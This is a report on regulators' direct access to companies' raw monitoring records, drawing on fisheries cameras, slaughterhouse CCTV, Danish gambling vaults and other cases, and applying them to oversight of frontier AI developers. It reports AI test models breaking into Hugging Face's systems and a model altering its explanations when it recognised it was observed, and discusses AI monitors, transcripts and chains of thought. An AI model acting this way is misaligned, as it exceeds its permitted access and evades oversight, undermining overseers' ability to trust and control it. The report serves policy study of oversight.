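# Government access to company monitoring data and recordings for safety oversight

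## What direct access means and which records are at issue

Direct access is an official's ability to see a company's original monitoring data without the company first selecting or summarising it. Regulators usually learn about a company's work from documents the company writes. In some industries, including aviation, fishing, meat production, nuclear power and finance, officials can also see the original recordings or signals under certain conditions.

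The idea of direct government access has recently come up for artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep detailed records of what those models do. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident and others like it prompted calls for independent oversight.

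In this report, the operator is the company that runs the regulated activity and makes the recordings. A raw recording is data, such as video, sensor readings or a full log, that no one has edited or summarised.

### Who holds the record, when, and who chooses

Whether an arrangement counts as direct access depends on who holds the record, when an official may see it, and who chooses what the official sees.

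Custody means physical possession of the records, which can lie with the operator, the regulator or a third party such as a data host. It matters because whoever has the only copy can lose, overwrite or alter it. Custody does not always give full control, however. A sealed store, for example, is an archive kept at the operator's site or at a host. The regulator can open it, and the operator can add records but cannot otherwise change the archive unnoticed.

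Timing covers both how soon an official sees a record and how much notice the company gets. An official may see a record as the instrument produces it, months later, on a fixed date, after an accident, or on any day without warning. A right to inspect records ten days after sending a letter differs from a right to inspect them on arrival.

Under this definition, whether access is direct depends mostly on who chooses what is shown. That choice is easy to overlook because it can look like a routine technical detail, such as the range of dates, the sampling interval or the fields left out of an export. A regular stream of data may not count as direct access. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests as a model for AI the data that payment companies supply to the UK's Office for National Statistics, but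 the office receives only aggregates. Being on site does not guarantee direct access either. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the inquiry was limited to seven questions agreed beforehand, and the researchers could not query the main model involved.

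Direct access concerns only what an official may see, which is separate from what the public may read. An evaluator could in principle see everything and publish very little. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

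### Five degrees of access to one tank

A hypothetical plant keeps a reactive liquid in a pressurised tank, and a gauge measures the pressure once a second. The pressure is normally about 4 bar. Company rules set a limit of 6 bar, and a relief valve opens automatically at 8. One night in February, the pressure jumps to 7.4 bar and stays there for four minutes, until the night shift vents the tank by hand.

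| Degree of access | Who holds the readings | When the official sees them | Who chooses what the official sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic report | Operator | Never; a summary arrives each quarter | Operator |
| Records on request | Operator, which sends a copy | After asking | Official names the subject, operator prepares the copy |
| Standing right to open the stored record | Operator or a host | Any day, after the event | Official |
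| Live feed | Regulator has its own copy | Within minutes | Official, among the channels in the feed |
| Inspector in the control room | Operator | As things happen, during the inspector's hours | Official, within the areas open to inspection |

With a periodic report, the company sends the regulator a page each quarter with the average pressure (4.0 bar) and the number of times the relief valve opened (zero). Both figures are true, but the regulator can't learn from them about the 240 high readings on the night in February. A quarter contains about 7.8 million readings, so those 240 raise the average by only about a ten-thousandth of a bar.

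An official who can request records would see the jump if she asked for that night's readings, but she has no particular reason to ask. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) raise the same objection to on-request powers over AI developers, because regulators must already know what to request and from whom. The operator also prepares the copy. If it exports hourly averages, the official sees only 4.2 bar for that hour and not the jump. A power to request records gives direct access only if the official sets the period and receives every reading in it.

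An official with a standing right to open a plant's stored records can check them without first suspecting a problem. For example, the official might search a tank's pressure log for readings above its 6 bar limit and find 240 in a row. However, the tank could have burst before the official looked. The right is also of little use if the plant overwrites its log after thirty days, so there needs to be a rule on how long the operator keeps the data. The data also needs some protection against tampering, such as a sealed store.

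A live feed sends monitoring data to the regulator as the operator's instruments produce it, or within minutes. An official can see the 7.4 pressure reading before the night shift has opened the vent, and the regulator keeps a copy that the plant cannot later alter. A person or an automatic alarm has to monitor the feed at all hours. The feed carries only the channels that the parties connected, so the official sees the pressure but not the reason for it.

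An inspector in the control room can read the gauges and also notice things that no sensor records, such as an alarm that the shift has silenced because it goes off every night, and can ask staff why. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites US law on nuclear power, banking and meat production as precedents for on-site evaluation, and Kwon and Casper describe nuclear inspectors who work at the plant with real-time access to its monitoring data. The nearest AI counterpart is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's.

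The order is only a rough ranking, because an inspector who leaves the site at six learns less about that February night than a colleague who reads the log in April. A regulator can also hold several of these powers at once.

### Product tests, incident reports and police requests

Governments already examine some AI models before release, but this is not direct access. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in allowing pre-release reviews by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Next Web reports that the centre has done more than 40 evaluations, often of versions whose safeguards the developer had reduced so that evaluators could test for dangerous capabilities. By August, Fortune (2026) was describing a reported 30-day review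 window in which submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs.

In such reviews the government produces new evidence by testing the model. These tests are worth doing, but they don't show what the model did in actual use. Stein and colleagues argued in 2024 that information from before release cannot fully predict a system's effects, because the risks depend on how people use it and what other tools they connect to it. Tying reviews to release also misses models that a developer uses only inside its own company. Kwon and Casper point out that most obligations in current AI rules are triggered by external release, although developers may use their most capable systems internally, with fewer safeguards and wider permissions.

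Mandatory incident reporting applies only when an event defined by law occurs. Suppose the tank's regulator requires a report whenever the relief valve opens. The valve stayed shut in February, so the plant does not have to report anything. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

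Incident reporting and direct access share an aim. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that one purpose of the European duty to report serious incidents is to narrow the information gap between frontier companies and government. But an incident report is the operator's account of an event it has noticed and classified. Kwon and Casper add that such reports capture failures but omit the normal operations that came before, so officials have no baseline for recognising a deviation.

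An official with direct access is checking the company itself. When police ask an email provider for a suspect's messages, by contrast, they are investigating the suspect, not the provider. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision modeled on that of banks, where officials can review internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees outside the normal investigatory process.

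This last distinction is weaker when the operator's records contain a lot of other people's communications. A pressure log contains no personal information, but an AI developer's records can include customers' conversations. A regulator who could open these records at will would have the access to every customer's conversations that the detective requests for one person's.

### Agents, transcripts, chains of thought and monitors

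An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) mentions an early example from OpenAI that uses a web browser as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling, and another that performs multi-step software engineering. An agent typically works in a loop. The model receives an instruction and writes a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next command. The loop continues until the task ends or something interrupts it.

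A transcript is the full record of one agent's run, including its instructions, actions, tool results and, where the developer keeps it, the model's reasoning. Anthropic uses the word in much the same sense and gives "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a trace as an end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. For a regulator, a transcript is the closest equivalent to the tank's second-by-second readings.

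An official who wants to know what an agent did, as opposed to what it wrote, needs records from the surrounding systems as well as the transcript. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked the flight, when only the database can show whether a reservation exists. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how far public sources can reveal a loss of control over AI, lists several such records: cloud providers' logs, billing records, network traffic data, and usage data from the internal interfaces through which programs call a model.

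The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working out what to do, before its action or answer. Investigators value it because actions alone are often ambiguous. For example, a deleted file looks the same whether the agent was clearing space or removing traces. However, the chain of thought may not match what led to the action. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports OpenAI's finding that in tests, GPT-6 Astra, a model it launched in September 2026, began to recognise when it was being observed and altered its explanations, although it still struggled to hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

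Transcripts accumulate faster than people can read them, so developers use monitors, software (often another AI model) that reads transcripts and flags suspect ones. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system.

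A regulator who received only those thousand alerts would see a selection made by the company's software, using thresholds the company set. OpenAI says the monitor caught every case that employees reported separately, as well as others. This is a useful check, but it does not show how many cases both the employees and the monitor missed.

### Evidence in one place, accounts in another

Frontier developers hold the best evidence of how their systems behave, and governments mostly receive descriptions of it. Kwon and Casper reviewed the rules as they stood in January 2026 and found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. Neither law requires developers to hand over the underlying evaluation data or the raw incident logs, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either for checking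 a summary against what happens inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) adds that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 more favourably. In its account, the law relies on companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. The paper also says that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, so the two readings are closer than they first appear. They differ over what material the state has when it begins to verify a claim.

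Some outsiders get more access. OpenAI has signed agreements with four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including monitoring systems. OpenAI selected the evaluators, and they have no government authority to demand records.

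The benefit of deeper access for oversight depends on the question an official is trying to answer. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which they varied access to the inside of a model, the number of queries and computing power. Extra access mattered less than more queries and computing power when estimating whether a small classifier treated two groups differently. It was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another. The experiment tested access to models' internal layers, not to logs, so it supports the case for direct access only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, since a regulator who doubts a company's summary is also asking whether the evidence is genuine.

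Whether officials could have a standing right to AI developers' records, or a live feed of them, is a harder question than whether they could have such access to the tank's log, which is a column of numbers. A transcript may contain source code that a competitor would pay for, a customer's medical question and a description of an unpatched security flaw. A single developer can produce tens of millions of transcripts in a few months.

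## What original recordings show that company reports leave out

The argument for showing officials raw recordings rests on five claims: companies gain by leaving things out of their reports; they can do so without writing anything false; the recordings contain what they left out; companies report more fully or behave better once officials can look at the recordings; and better reporting makes the activity safer. There is evidence on each claim, much of it from New Zealand's fishing boats, but it supports some claims much better than others.

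### Why an operator would leave something out

In New Zealand, a commercial fisher who accidentally kills a protected dolphin or seabird commits no offence, but failing to report it is one. Skippers still have a reason to stay silent, because Fisheries New Zealand, the government's fisheries agency, says its responses to such incidents range from education to restrictions and closures. A skipper who reports a death can lose access to a fishing ground, as can his neighbours, while one who stays silent faces no consequences unless someone else saw.

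The Otago Daily Times' *Fisher's fine for unreported dolphin death not enough* describes a dolphin death that a skipper left out of his catch report. The boat was fishing with set nets off Otago when its camera recorded a cut net and a dead Hector's dolphin, an endangered species found only in New Zealand, sinking to the sea floor. The skipper answered no to the report's question about protected species. He told fisheries officers that the animal was a shag or a shark, and later said in a formal interview that it was a common dolphin. He pleaded guilty, and the court fined him 5,000 New Zealand dollars for failing to report the death.

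The government also puts human observers on some boats, which allows a wider comparison than one skipper's case. In *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020) counted the seabirds that fishers reported catching on snapper boats using bottom longlines, which are long lines of baited hooks laid near the seabed. In the years before a camera trial began in 2016, the boats outside the trial reported 103 birds from 45 million hooks when they had no observer aboard. With an observer aboard, they reported 76 birds from 1 million hooks, a rate 33 times as high. In a statistical model that allowed for season and year, the rate was about 13 times as high, with a 95 percent range from 4 to 42.

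The model did not account for location, which matters because observers had disproportionately covered boats working further offshore, where black petrels are common (Meyer and Hickcox 2023, *Comparing results of black petrel capture interactions with bottom longlines*). Some omissions are also innocent, since a fisher busy on deck may not notice a bird or may not know its species. Still, location and innocent omissions would need to have large effects to produce a factor of 13.

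### A robotaxi report with a gap in it

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misread the collision as a side impact, so the car then steered towards the kerb and dragged her about six metres.

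Cruise's staff met officials the next day, and the two sides disagree about what the officials saw. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which had licensed the cars, said in its suspension order that the video Cruise played ended when the taxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any later movement. The department said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the full version. It found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging.

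Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, described the collision but left out what followed, and a bad connection does not explain that omission. Every sentence in such a report can be accurate and the reader can still believe that the taxi hit the woman and stopped.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The state's Public Utilities Commission later fined the company $112,500, and the federal regulator fined it $1.5 million in September 2024. That November, Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement and admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. An omission can therefore make a report legally false. Officials were able to penalize Cruise only because they eventually saw the rest of the recording.

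Both accounts of the meeting support giving officials their own copy of the recording. If the department is right, Cruise chose where the clip ended. If Quinn Emanuel is right, Cruise played the complete recording, but some officials missed its most important seconds and had no copy to review afterwards.

### What cameras caught and fishers did not report

The simplest way to check whether a recording contains more than a report is to count the same events in both. Meyer and Hickcox did this for black petrels, a threatened seabird, on small longline boats off north-eastern New Zealand over four fishing years from October 2016. On the trips where reviewers watched the footage, they found 31 black petrels, while the fishers had reported 20.

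| Monitoring on the trip | Hooks set | Black petrels found on footage | Black petrels reported by fishers | Fishers' reports per million hooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, footage reviewed | 6.0 million | 31 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Camera, footage not reviewed | 8.8 million | not counted | 18 | 2.0 |
| No camera or observer | 32.6 million | none available | 18 | 0.6 |

The rates probably overstate the cameras' effect, because the trial's organisers picked boats that fished where black petrels are common. Meyer and Hickcox also found no clear difference between monitored and unmonitored trips for seabirds as a whole. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from fishers recording black petrels only as "petrel", which leaves those birds out of the black petrel count.

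People reviewing footage also miss things. When researchers attached dummy birds to the lines, reviewers found 89 percent of them, and 94 percent after several viewings.

Footage can also supply detail that a report lacks. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Annual Report to the Commission Part 1* (2026), which New Zealand submitted to the body that manages tuna in the western Pacific, covers boats that fish for tuna and swordfish with longlines near the surface. In 2025 their crews reported 184 seabirds, but recorded 120 of them only as unidentified smaller albatrosses or as unidentified petrels, prions or shearwaters. Seabird experts working from camera footage could identify the species in 97 percent of cases.

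By 2025, fishers were reporting 97 percent of the protected-species captures that reviewers found in the camera footage, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries. This is the newest official figure, and it comes from only 16 boats. It excludes captures that the reviewers missed and those on the 8 percent of hooks that the cameras did not monitor, often because of a technical fault. Crews may report this fully only because they know the cameras are there, so the 97 percent match doesn't show that the cameras are no longer needed.

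### Reports rise when someone may be watching

The snapper trial is the best test of that possibility. Nine boats carried cameras voluntarily from October 2016. In the seven years before the trial, their crews reported 126 seabirds from 28.7 million hooks fished without an observer. In the first two years of the trial, they reported 74 from 8.3 million. The reported rate doubled from 4.4 to 8.9 birds per million hooks, while on boats outside the trial it fell from 2.3 to 1.5.

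Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham then fitted a model that allowed for season, location and differences between boats. Using the whole fleet, they estimated that reports were 2.2 times as high with a camera aboard (95 percent range 1.4 to 3.8). Using only the boats in the trial, they estimated 1.6 times, with a range of 0.9 to 2.9, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The higher estimate depends partly on boats that never volunteered and had reported fewer birds from the start.

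The same trial included boats fishing for bluenose, a deeper-water fish. These boats reported catching no birds on 3.1 million hooks before they had cameras, and 26 birds on fewer than 0.7 million hooks afterwards. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham considered these data too sparse to model and could not say why reporting rose. Crews may have expected reviewers to find any bird they left out, or taking part in the trial may have made them more aware of the problem.

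Compulsory cameras followed in stages from August 2023, starting with the boats that posed the greatest risk to protected species. Bolger (2024), in *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels*, gave the responsible minister the first results in February. He compared boats' reports since installation with the same boats' reports from 2018 until installation. Reported dolphin captures were 2.5 times as high, reported albatross interactions were 3.7 times as high, and the reported volume of discarded fish was up 30 percent. By 1 April, when 127 boats had cameras, reported dolphin captures were up sevenfold and discards 46 percent, according to RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024). A year later, reported dolphin captures were 6.1 times as high, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras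 increase*, and Fisheries New Zealand called the change in reporting sustained.

A ratio that rises from 2.5 to 7 in under two months must be based on very few dolphins. *Fisheries New Zealand reports second highest levels Hectors dolphin bycatch decade* gives later annual counts of 15 Hector's dolphins caught in 2024 and 8 in 2025, and the agency attributes these high levels to better reporting. One of the eight appeared on video but not in the boat's report. Small numbers are also a problem for the discard figures. Tiff Bock of the industry body Seafood New Zealand points out that an increase of 950 percent can amount to about one extra fish each time a boat sets and hauls its gear.

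Jeremy Helson, the body's chief executive, told RNZ that the rise in reporting came mostly from people being more vigilant with cameras aboard, and that seasonal variation probably contributed because the figures covered only part of the year. Greenpeace's *Cameras reveal mass underreporting of dolphin albatross and fish bycatch* treats the same numbers as proof that the fleet had misreported for decades. Both accounts imply past underreporting, because if crews report more now that they are more careful, they reported less than they should have before.

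The official comparison has no control group, so it can't separate the cameras' effect from that of anything else that changed after 2018. Neither side mentioned this. Crews on surface longline boats, for example, reported catching 0.053 seabirds per thousand hooks in 2020 and 0.175 in 2023, before compulsory cameras reached that fleet in January 2024. The 2024 rate was 0.201, about twice the average for 2018 to 2023 but only 15 percent above the 2023 rate. Some of the extra captures may also have been found by reviewers rather than reported by crews, since Fisheries New Zealand works with fishers to correct their entries when footage reveals an error.

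Cameras very probably made New Zealand's fishers report more captures. Reporting was higher with cameras in both the trial and the rollout, and Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham cite an Australian fishery where reported seabird captures rose ninefold after cameras arrived. The best-supported estimate for seabirds is that reporting about doubled. The sevenfold figure for dolphins is too unstable to measure how much any industry hides.

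### Better figures without better conduct

A company can also change its figures without changing what it does. Coal power plants in China have instruments in their chimneys that continuously measure sulphur dioxide and send the readings to the authorities. In July 2014, a stricter emission limit took effect for existing plants. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the plants' readings with NASA satellite measurements. The plants' instruments showed a fall in sulphur dioxide of about 14 percent. But in the regions with the strictest new limit, where plants had the most to gain from low readings, the satellite data did not show a matching fall.

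A satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide above an area, including emissions from other sources, so the comparison can't prove that any one plant falsified its data. It does show that a raw reading is only as reliable as the instrument that produced it, and the plants ran their own monitors. In New Zealand, the government owns the cameras, and the footage goes to a secure archive where government reviewers choose what to watch. An AI developer's transcripts are more like the plants' chimney readings, because the developer's own software writes them.

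An organization may really improve its conduct, but only while it is being monitored. Many air-quality monitors in the United States took a sample only once every six days, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to show that pollution was higher on the unmonitored days, by less than 2 percent on average. The gap was widest when a city was in danger of breaking the federal limit. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that they were helping to hold pollution down while the monitor was running. The monitors gave accurate readings, but those readings understated pollution on the other days.

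Officials should therefore choose what to review after the event, in a way that operators cannot predict. New Zealand's system mostly works this way. The cameras record all fishing, and reviewers watch only part of the footage, largely picked at random. This seems to be enough to affect reporting, since crews whose footage nobody reviewed still reported black petrels at more than three times the rate of crews without cameras. The effect would be weaker if crews knew that some periods would never be reviewed. Chelsea McGaw of the conservation group Forest & Bird objected on these grounds to a proposal to let boats switch their cameras off at anchor and on the way to and from port.

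### Fewer violations, but not fewer crashes

US law limits how long truckers may drive before resting. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck moves. Truckers challenged the requirement in court as an unconstitutional search.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of requiring electronic logging devices in trucks. Most of the largest trucking companies already used the devices, so the rule changed little for them, and the small companies could be compared with them. Violations of the limits on driving hours fell, most of all among the small companies, but crashes did not. Citations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, rose among the small companies, likely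 because drivers who could no longer exceed the limits tried to cover the same distance in less time.

Crashes are rare, so the study could have missed a small improvement, but it is still the most direct evidence on whether better records lead to greater safety, and it is discouraging. The device records hours because they are easy to measure. Tiredness and speed are more closely tied to the danger, and the rule left drivers free to trade one for the other.

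The fishing data are also inconclusive. Reported seabird captures on surface longlines fell from 0.201 per thousand hooks in 2024 to 0.123 in 2025. But in October 2024 the government also tightened the rules on protecting birds, requiring either shielded hooks or three other measures together. The ministry warns against simple comparisons between years.

In one case, officials acted on what crews reported. Surface longline crews reported catching 40 leatherback turtles in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and the fleet is now under a plan with escalating measures. Crews caught two in the first three months of 2026, which is normally turtle season. That is encouraging, but the count also fell from 49 in 2021 to 13 in 2022, before the fleet had cameras.

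Better data can also help the operator. When Meyer and Hickcox added camera footage to the model that estimates how many black petrels the longline fleet catches, the estimate went down. The earlier estimates had relied on human observers, who had spent too much of their time where petrels are most common. A regulator using the old estimate might have restricted the fleet more than was needed to protect the birds.

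Direct access is therefore easier to justify as a way to get accurate information than as a safety measure in itself. The evidence for it is strongest where the operator does not control the instrument and cannot tell when someone will look. Its effect on safety depends on whether the recording captures the danger itself and on what officials do after seeing it.

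## Stored recordings that officials can open

How much an official can trust a stored recording depends on who has kept it since the event. English slaughterhouses keep their own camera footage. Danish gambling companies also keep their own records, but under a seal that the regulator can check. US airlines pool flight data with an outside research organisation.

### Cameras in English slaughterhouses

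An official vet must be present whenever an English slaughterhouse operates, but one person cannot watch the unloading, stunning and killing all at once. After campaigners secretly filmed workers kicking and punching animals, the government promised to make cameras compulsory. In the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Draft Mandatory Use Of Closed Circuit Television In Slaughterhouses (England) Regulations 2018* (2018), the minister said that about half of red meat plants and 70 percent of poultry plants had installed cameras voluntarily by 2016. Fewer than 40 percent of the plants with cameras had one where workers stunned the animals.

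*The Mandatory Use of Closed Circuit Television in Slaughterhouses (England) Regulations 2018* require every operator to install cameras that give "a complete and clear image" of killing and related work wherever live animals are present. The system must run whenever live animals are on the site, including overnight. The operator must keep the footage for 90 days and protect its integrity and quality. Inspectors must be able to view or take footage without interrupting the recording, and copies must be as good as the original.

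An inspector who has entered a slaughterhouse to enforce animal welfare law may watch, copy or seize the footage without first suspecting an offence. This power was the main legal change. Previously, vets could seize recordings only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had broken the rules. Almost a fifth of the plants with cameras had told the Food Standards Agency, which employs or contracts the vets, that they would not allow unrestricted viewing.

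An operator who refuses access without reasonable cause commits an offence. The penalty is a fine, with no maximum set in the regulations, and directors are personally liable if they consented to the offence or it resulted from their neglect. An inspector who finds a breach of the camera rules can also order the plant to slow down or stop until it fixes the problem. The order stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal suspends it.

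The Food Standards Agency's *Manual for Official Controls* lists vets, meat hygiene inspectors, auditors and criminal investigators as the people who may view the footage. In England, a council officer investigating cruelty during transport cannot use these powers, and the vet may not request the footage on the officer's behalf. Wales, which adopted its own camera rules in 2024, allows this. The public has no right to see the footage anywhere, because it remains the operator's property and freedom of information law covers only public bodies.

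A slaughterhouse may have someone in the room while an inspector watches its recordings, but the Food Standards Agency's *Animal welfare* (2020) says that the law does not require it. So an official can choose when to open the archive and which recordings to watch.

### Fifteen minutes a day

During the debate, the opposition spokesman David Drew warned that "somebody has to look at all the tapes". The agency's manual now requires the vet to watch at least 15 minutes on each working day, at normal speed. Where possible, the vet should watch both live pictures and randomly chosen past footage. Once a month the vet checks that 90 days of recordings are still there.

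An industry respondent to the government's consultation estimated that a large plant with many cameras produces about 675 days of footage in a 90-day period. A vet who watched only the minimum fifteen minutes on each of those 90 days would see 22.5 hours out of roughly 16,200, or 0.14 percent. The share would be higher if the vet watched several cameras on one screen. The manual tells inspectors not to ask for copies of all 90 days unless they have evidence of breaches throughout the period.

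The archive is therefore most useful once an inspector has a date and a place to check. A vet who sees a badly stunned animal on Thursday can check whether the same worker made the same mistake on Monday. Defra's *The Mandatory Use of Closed Circuit Television in Slaughterhouses (England) Regulations 2018* (2023), the environment department's review of the rules, counted 117 cases between 2019 and 2022 in which past footage supported enforcement action. At least one led to a successful prosecution. In 2020/21, at least 10 percent of the breaches found in slaughterhouses were identified by viewing live or past footage, and inspectors drew on footage in 13 of the 39 cases where they suspended or revoked a worker's licence.

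It is harder to establish whether animals suffered less. Major and critical welfare breaches fell by 30 percent in 2020/21, but the previous year's total included 98 breaches connected with introducing the new rules. Without those, the fall was 11 percent. Many plants had cameras before 2018, so there was no clear baseline, and better monitoring can raise the number of recorded breaches even as conduct improves. The pandemic also changed how vets worked that year. Defra calls the cameras a plausible contributor to the fall, and these figures don't support a much stronger claim.

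The department first estimated that the rules would cost £2.6 million over ten years, but the review put the cost at £9.7 million. Cameras lasted about five years instead of the expected ten, and the first estimate had left out the cost to industry of the vets' viewing time.

The review also found a problem with leaving footage in the operator's custody. Inspectors had formally requested footage and received it late, or learned that it no longer existed. Operators' explanations included an engineer accidentally erasing the disk, a fire in the system, a break-in and a stolen hard drive. Any of these could be true, but an inspector who never had a copy cannot tell whether the loss was accidental or deliberate. An operator may also worry less about the maximum penalty for failing to keep footage than about what the footage shows. Some respondents wanted stricter duties to retain and hand over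 recordings, but the department decided that the existing balance between enforcement and cost was right.

### Why abattoirs preferred live viewing

The Association of Independent Meat Suppliers, a trade body, supported compulsory cameras in principle and did not object to officials watching them live. Bannister, writing for the security trade site IFSEC Global, quotes its head of policy, Norman Bagley, proposing "unrestricted access to real-time footage" for vets. But Bagley objected to letting them review months of recordings and start prosecutions based on what they found. He called that unprecedented and said nobody would contemplate it for staff in hospitals or care homes.

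Other operators held similar views. Defra's *Mandatory Closed Circuit Television (CCTV) recording in slaughterhouses* (2017), which summarises the consultation, reports that eight abattoirs opposed unrestricted access to live and stored footage, one supported it and four did not answer. Most wanted officials to ask first and to watch with company staff present. Some industry bodies warned of "fishing trips" through the archive. Abattoirs that opposed the 90-day rule suggested keeping footage for 7 to 14 days, which they thought was long enough to deal with a welfare incident. The government chose 90 days so that a vet who noticed a bad practice could find out how long it had been going on.

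These responses suggest that the slaughterhouse operators feared stored footage more than live viewing. Someone watching live has to be looking at the right camera at the right moment, and staff may know when the vet is in the viewing room. With stored footage, an inspector who discovers one incident can look back through three months of recordings for similar ones, replay doubtful moments, and give a court the recording.

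In the same article, Simon Lambert, a camera consultant, asked whether the association wanted to weaken the evidence in prosecutions, since a prosecution always concerns something that has already happened. The association, however, said its concern was for the workers. A worker on camera all day has more to lose from a searchable archive than from a passing glance, even if he has done nothing wrong. The Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, told the consultation that compulsory cameras could be a justifiable interference with workers' privacy if operators told staff about them and limited access to people who needed it.

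The evidence on operators' preferences is thin, consisting of one trade body's statement and answers from 13 abattoirs. Abattoirs already have a vet on site, who could see most of what a live feed shows by walking over to look. A company with no inspector on site might find a live feed much more intrusive.

### The Danish gambling vault

Denmark licenses online gambling companies on condition that they keep records in a form that the state can collect and check. Each company runs a server called a SAFE for this purpose. The Danish Ministry of Taxation's *Instructions for technical requirements* (2012) sets out how records reach the server.

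Suppose a player stakes 100 kroner on a football match. The company's betting system saves the stake in its own database, which the Danish Gambling Authority has no access to. The company's software then copies the transaction into a standard record, a file whose fields and format are set by the authority. There are 18 types of standard record, covering games from poker to pool betting. For a bet like this one, the company must store new transactions at least every five minutes. When the company settles the bet after the match, it files a second record with the winnings, linked to the first by a shared transaction number.

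To seal the records, the company requests a token from the authority's computer. It packs the records into a compressed file and uses the token to calculate a message authentication code, a short string that depends on both the file's contents and a secret key. It then closes the token, and the authority receives the code. If anyone later alters the file, it will no longer match the code.

The sealed file goes into a dated folder on the SAFE. The Danish Gambling Authority asks each company for the server's address, a username and a password, so that it can log in without asking each time (*Information regarding SAFE*). The authority collects the file, recalculates the code and compares it with the one it received. Its staff can then search the records, for example for every bet made under one player's identifier. The system is still in use, and the Danish Gambling Authority (2025) updated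 the encryption that companies must use to connect to it.

This arrangement protects against losses like the slaughterhouses' burned and stolen disks better than a retention rule does, because once the authority has collected a file, the evidence survives even if the company loses its own copy. Companies also have a strong reason to cooperate. When the record format changed in June 2012, the ministry warned that companies that failed to switch might not have their one-year licences converted to five-year ones.

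The vault gives officials only limited direct access, because it holds a translation of the company's database made by the company's own software. For casino games, the company may choose to report every spin or only each completed session. If it reports only sessions, officials cannot examine individual spins. Also, under the 2012 instructions a token was valid for 24 hours, so a company could alter a record made in the morning before sealing it that night.

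The Netherlands borrowed much of this design when it opened its online gambling market in 2021. Dutch companies must keep a control database that the regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, can open. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Assessment scheme 1.4*, which inspection bodies use to test gambling systems, says it follows the Danish framework as closely as possible and adds requirements specific to the Netherlands. Following the Danish framework saved time because inspection bodies could apply existing standards.

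### Flight data that airlines share

An organisation other than the operator or the regulator can also hold the data. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme began in 2007 as a joint effort of US airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has hosted and analysed the programme's data.

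Much of the material comes from programmes that airlines join voluntarily. In one, an airline downloads the readings its aircraft record on ordinary flights, such as speed, altitude and rate of descent, and looks for risky patterns. One airline might see a few unusually fast approaches to a particular runway and blame its own pilots. An analyst with data from many airlines can see that everyone comes in too fast there, probably because of the design of the approach.

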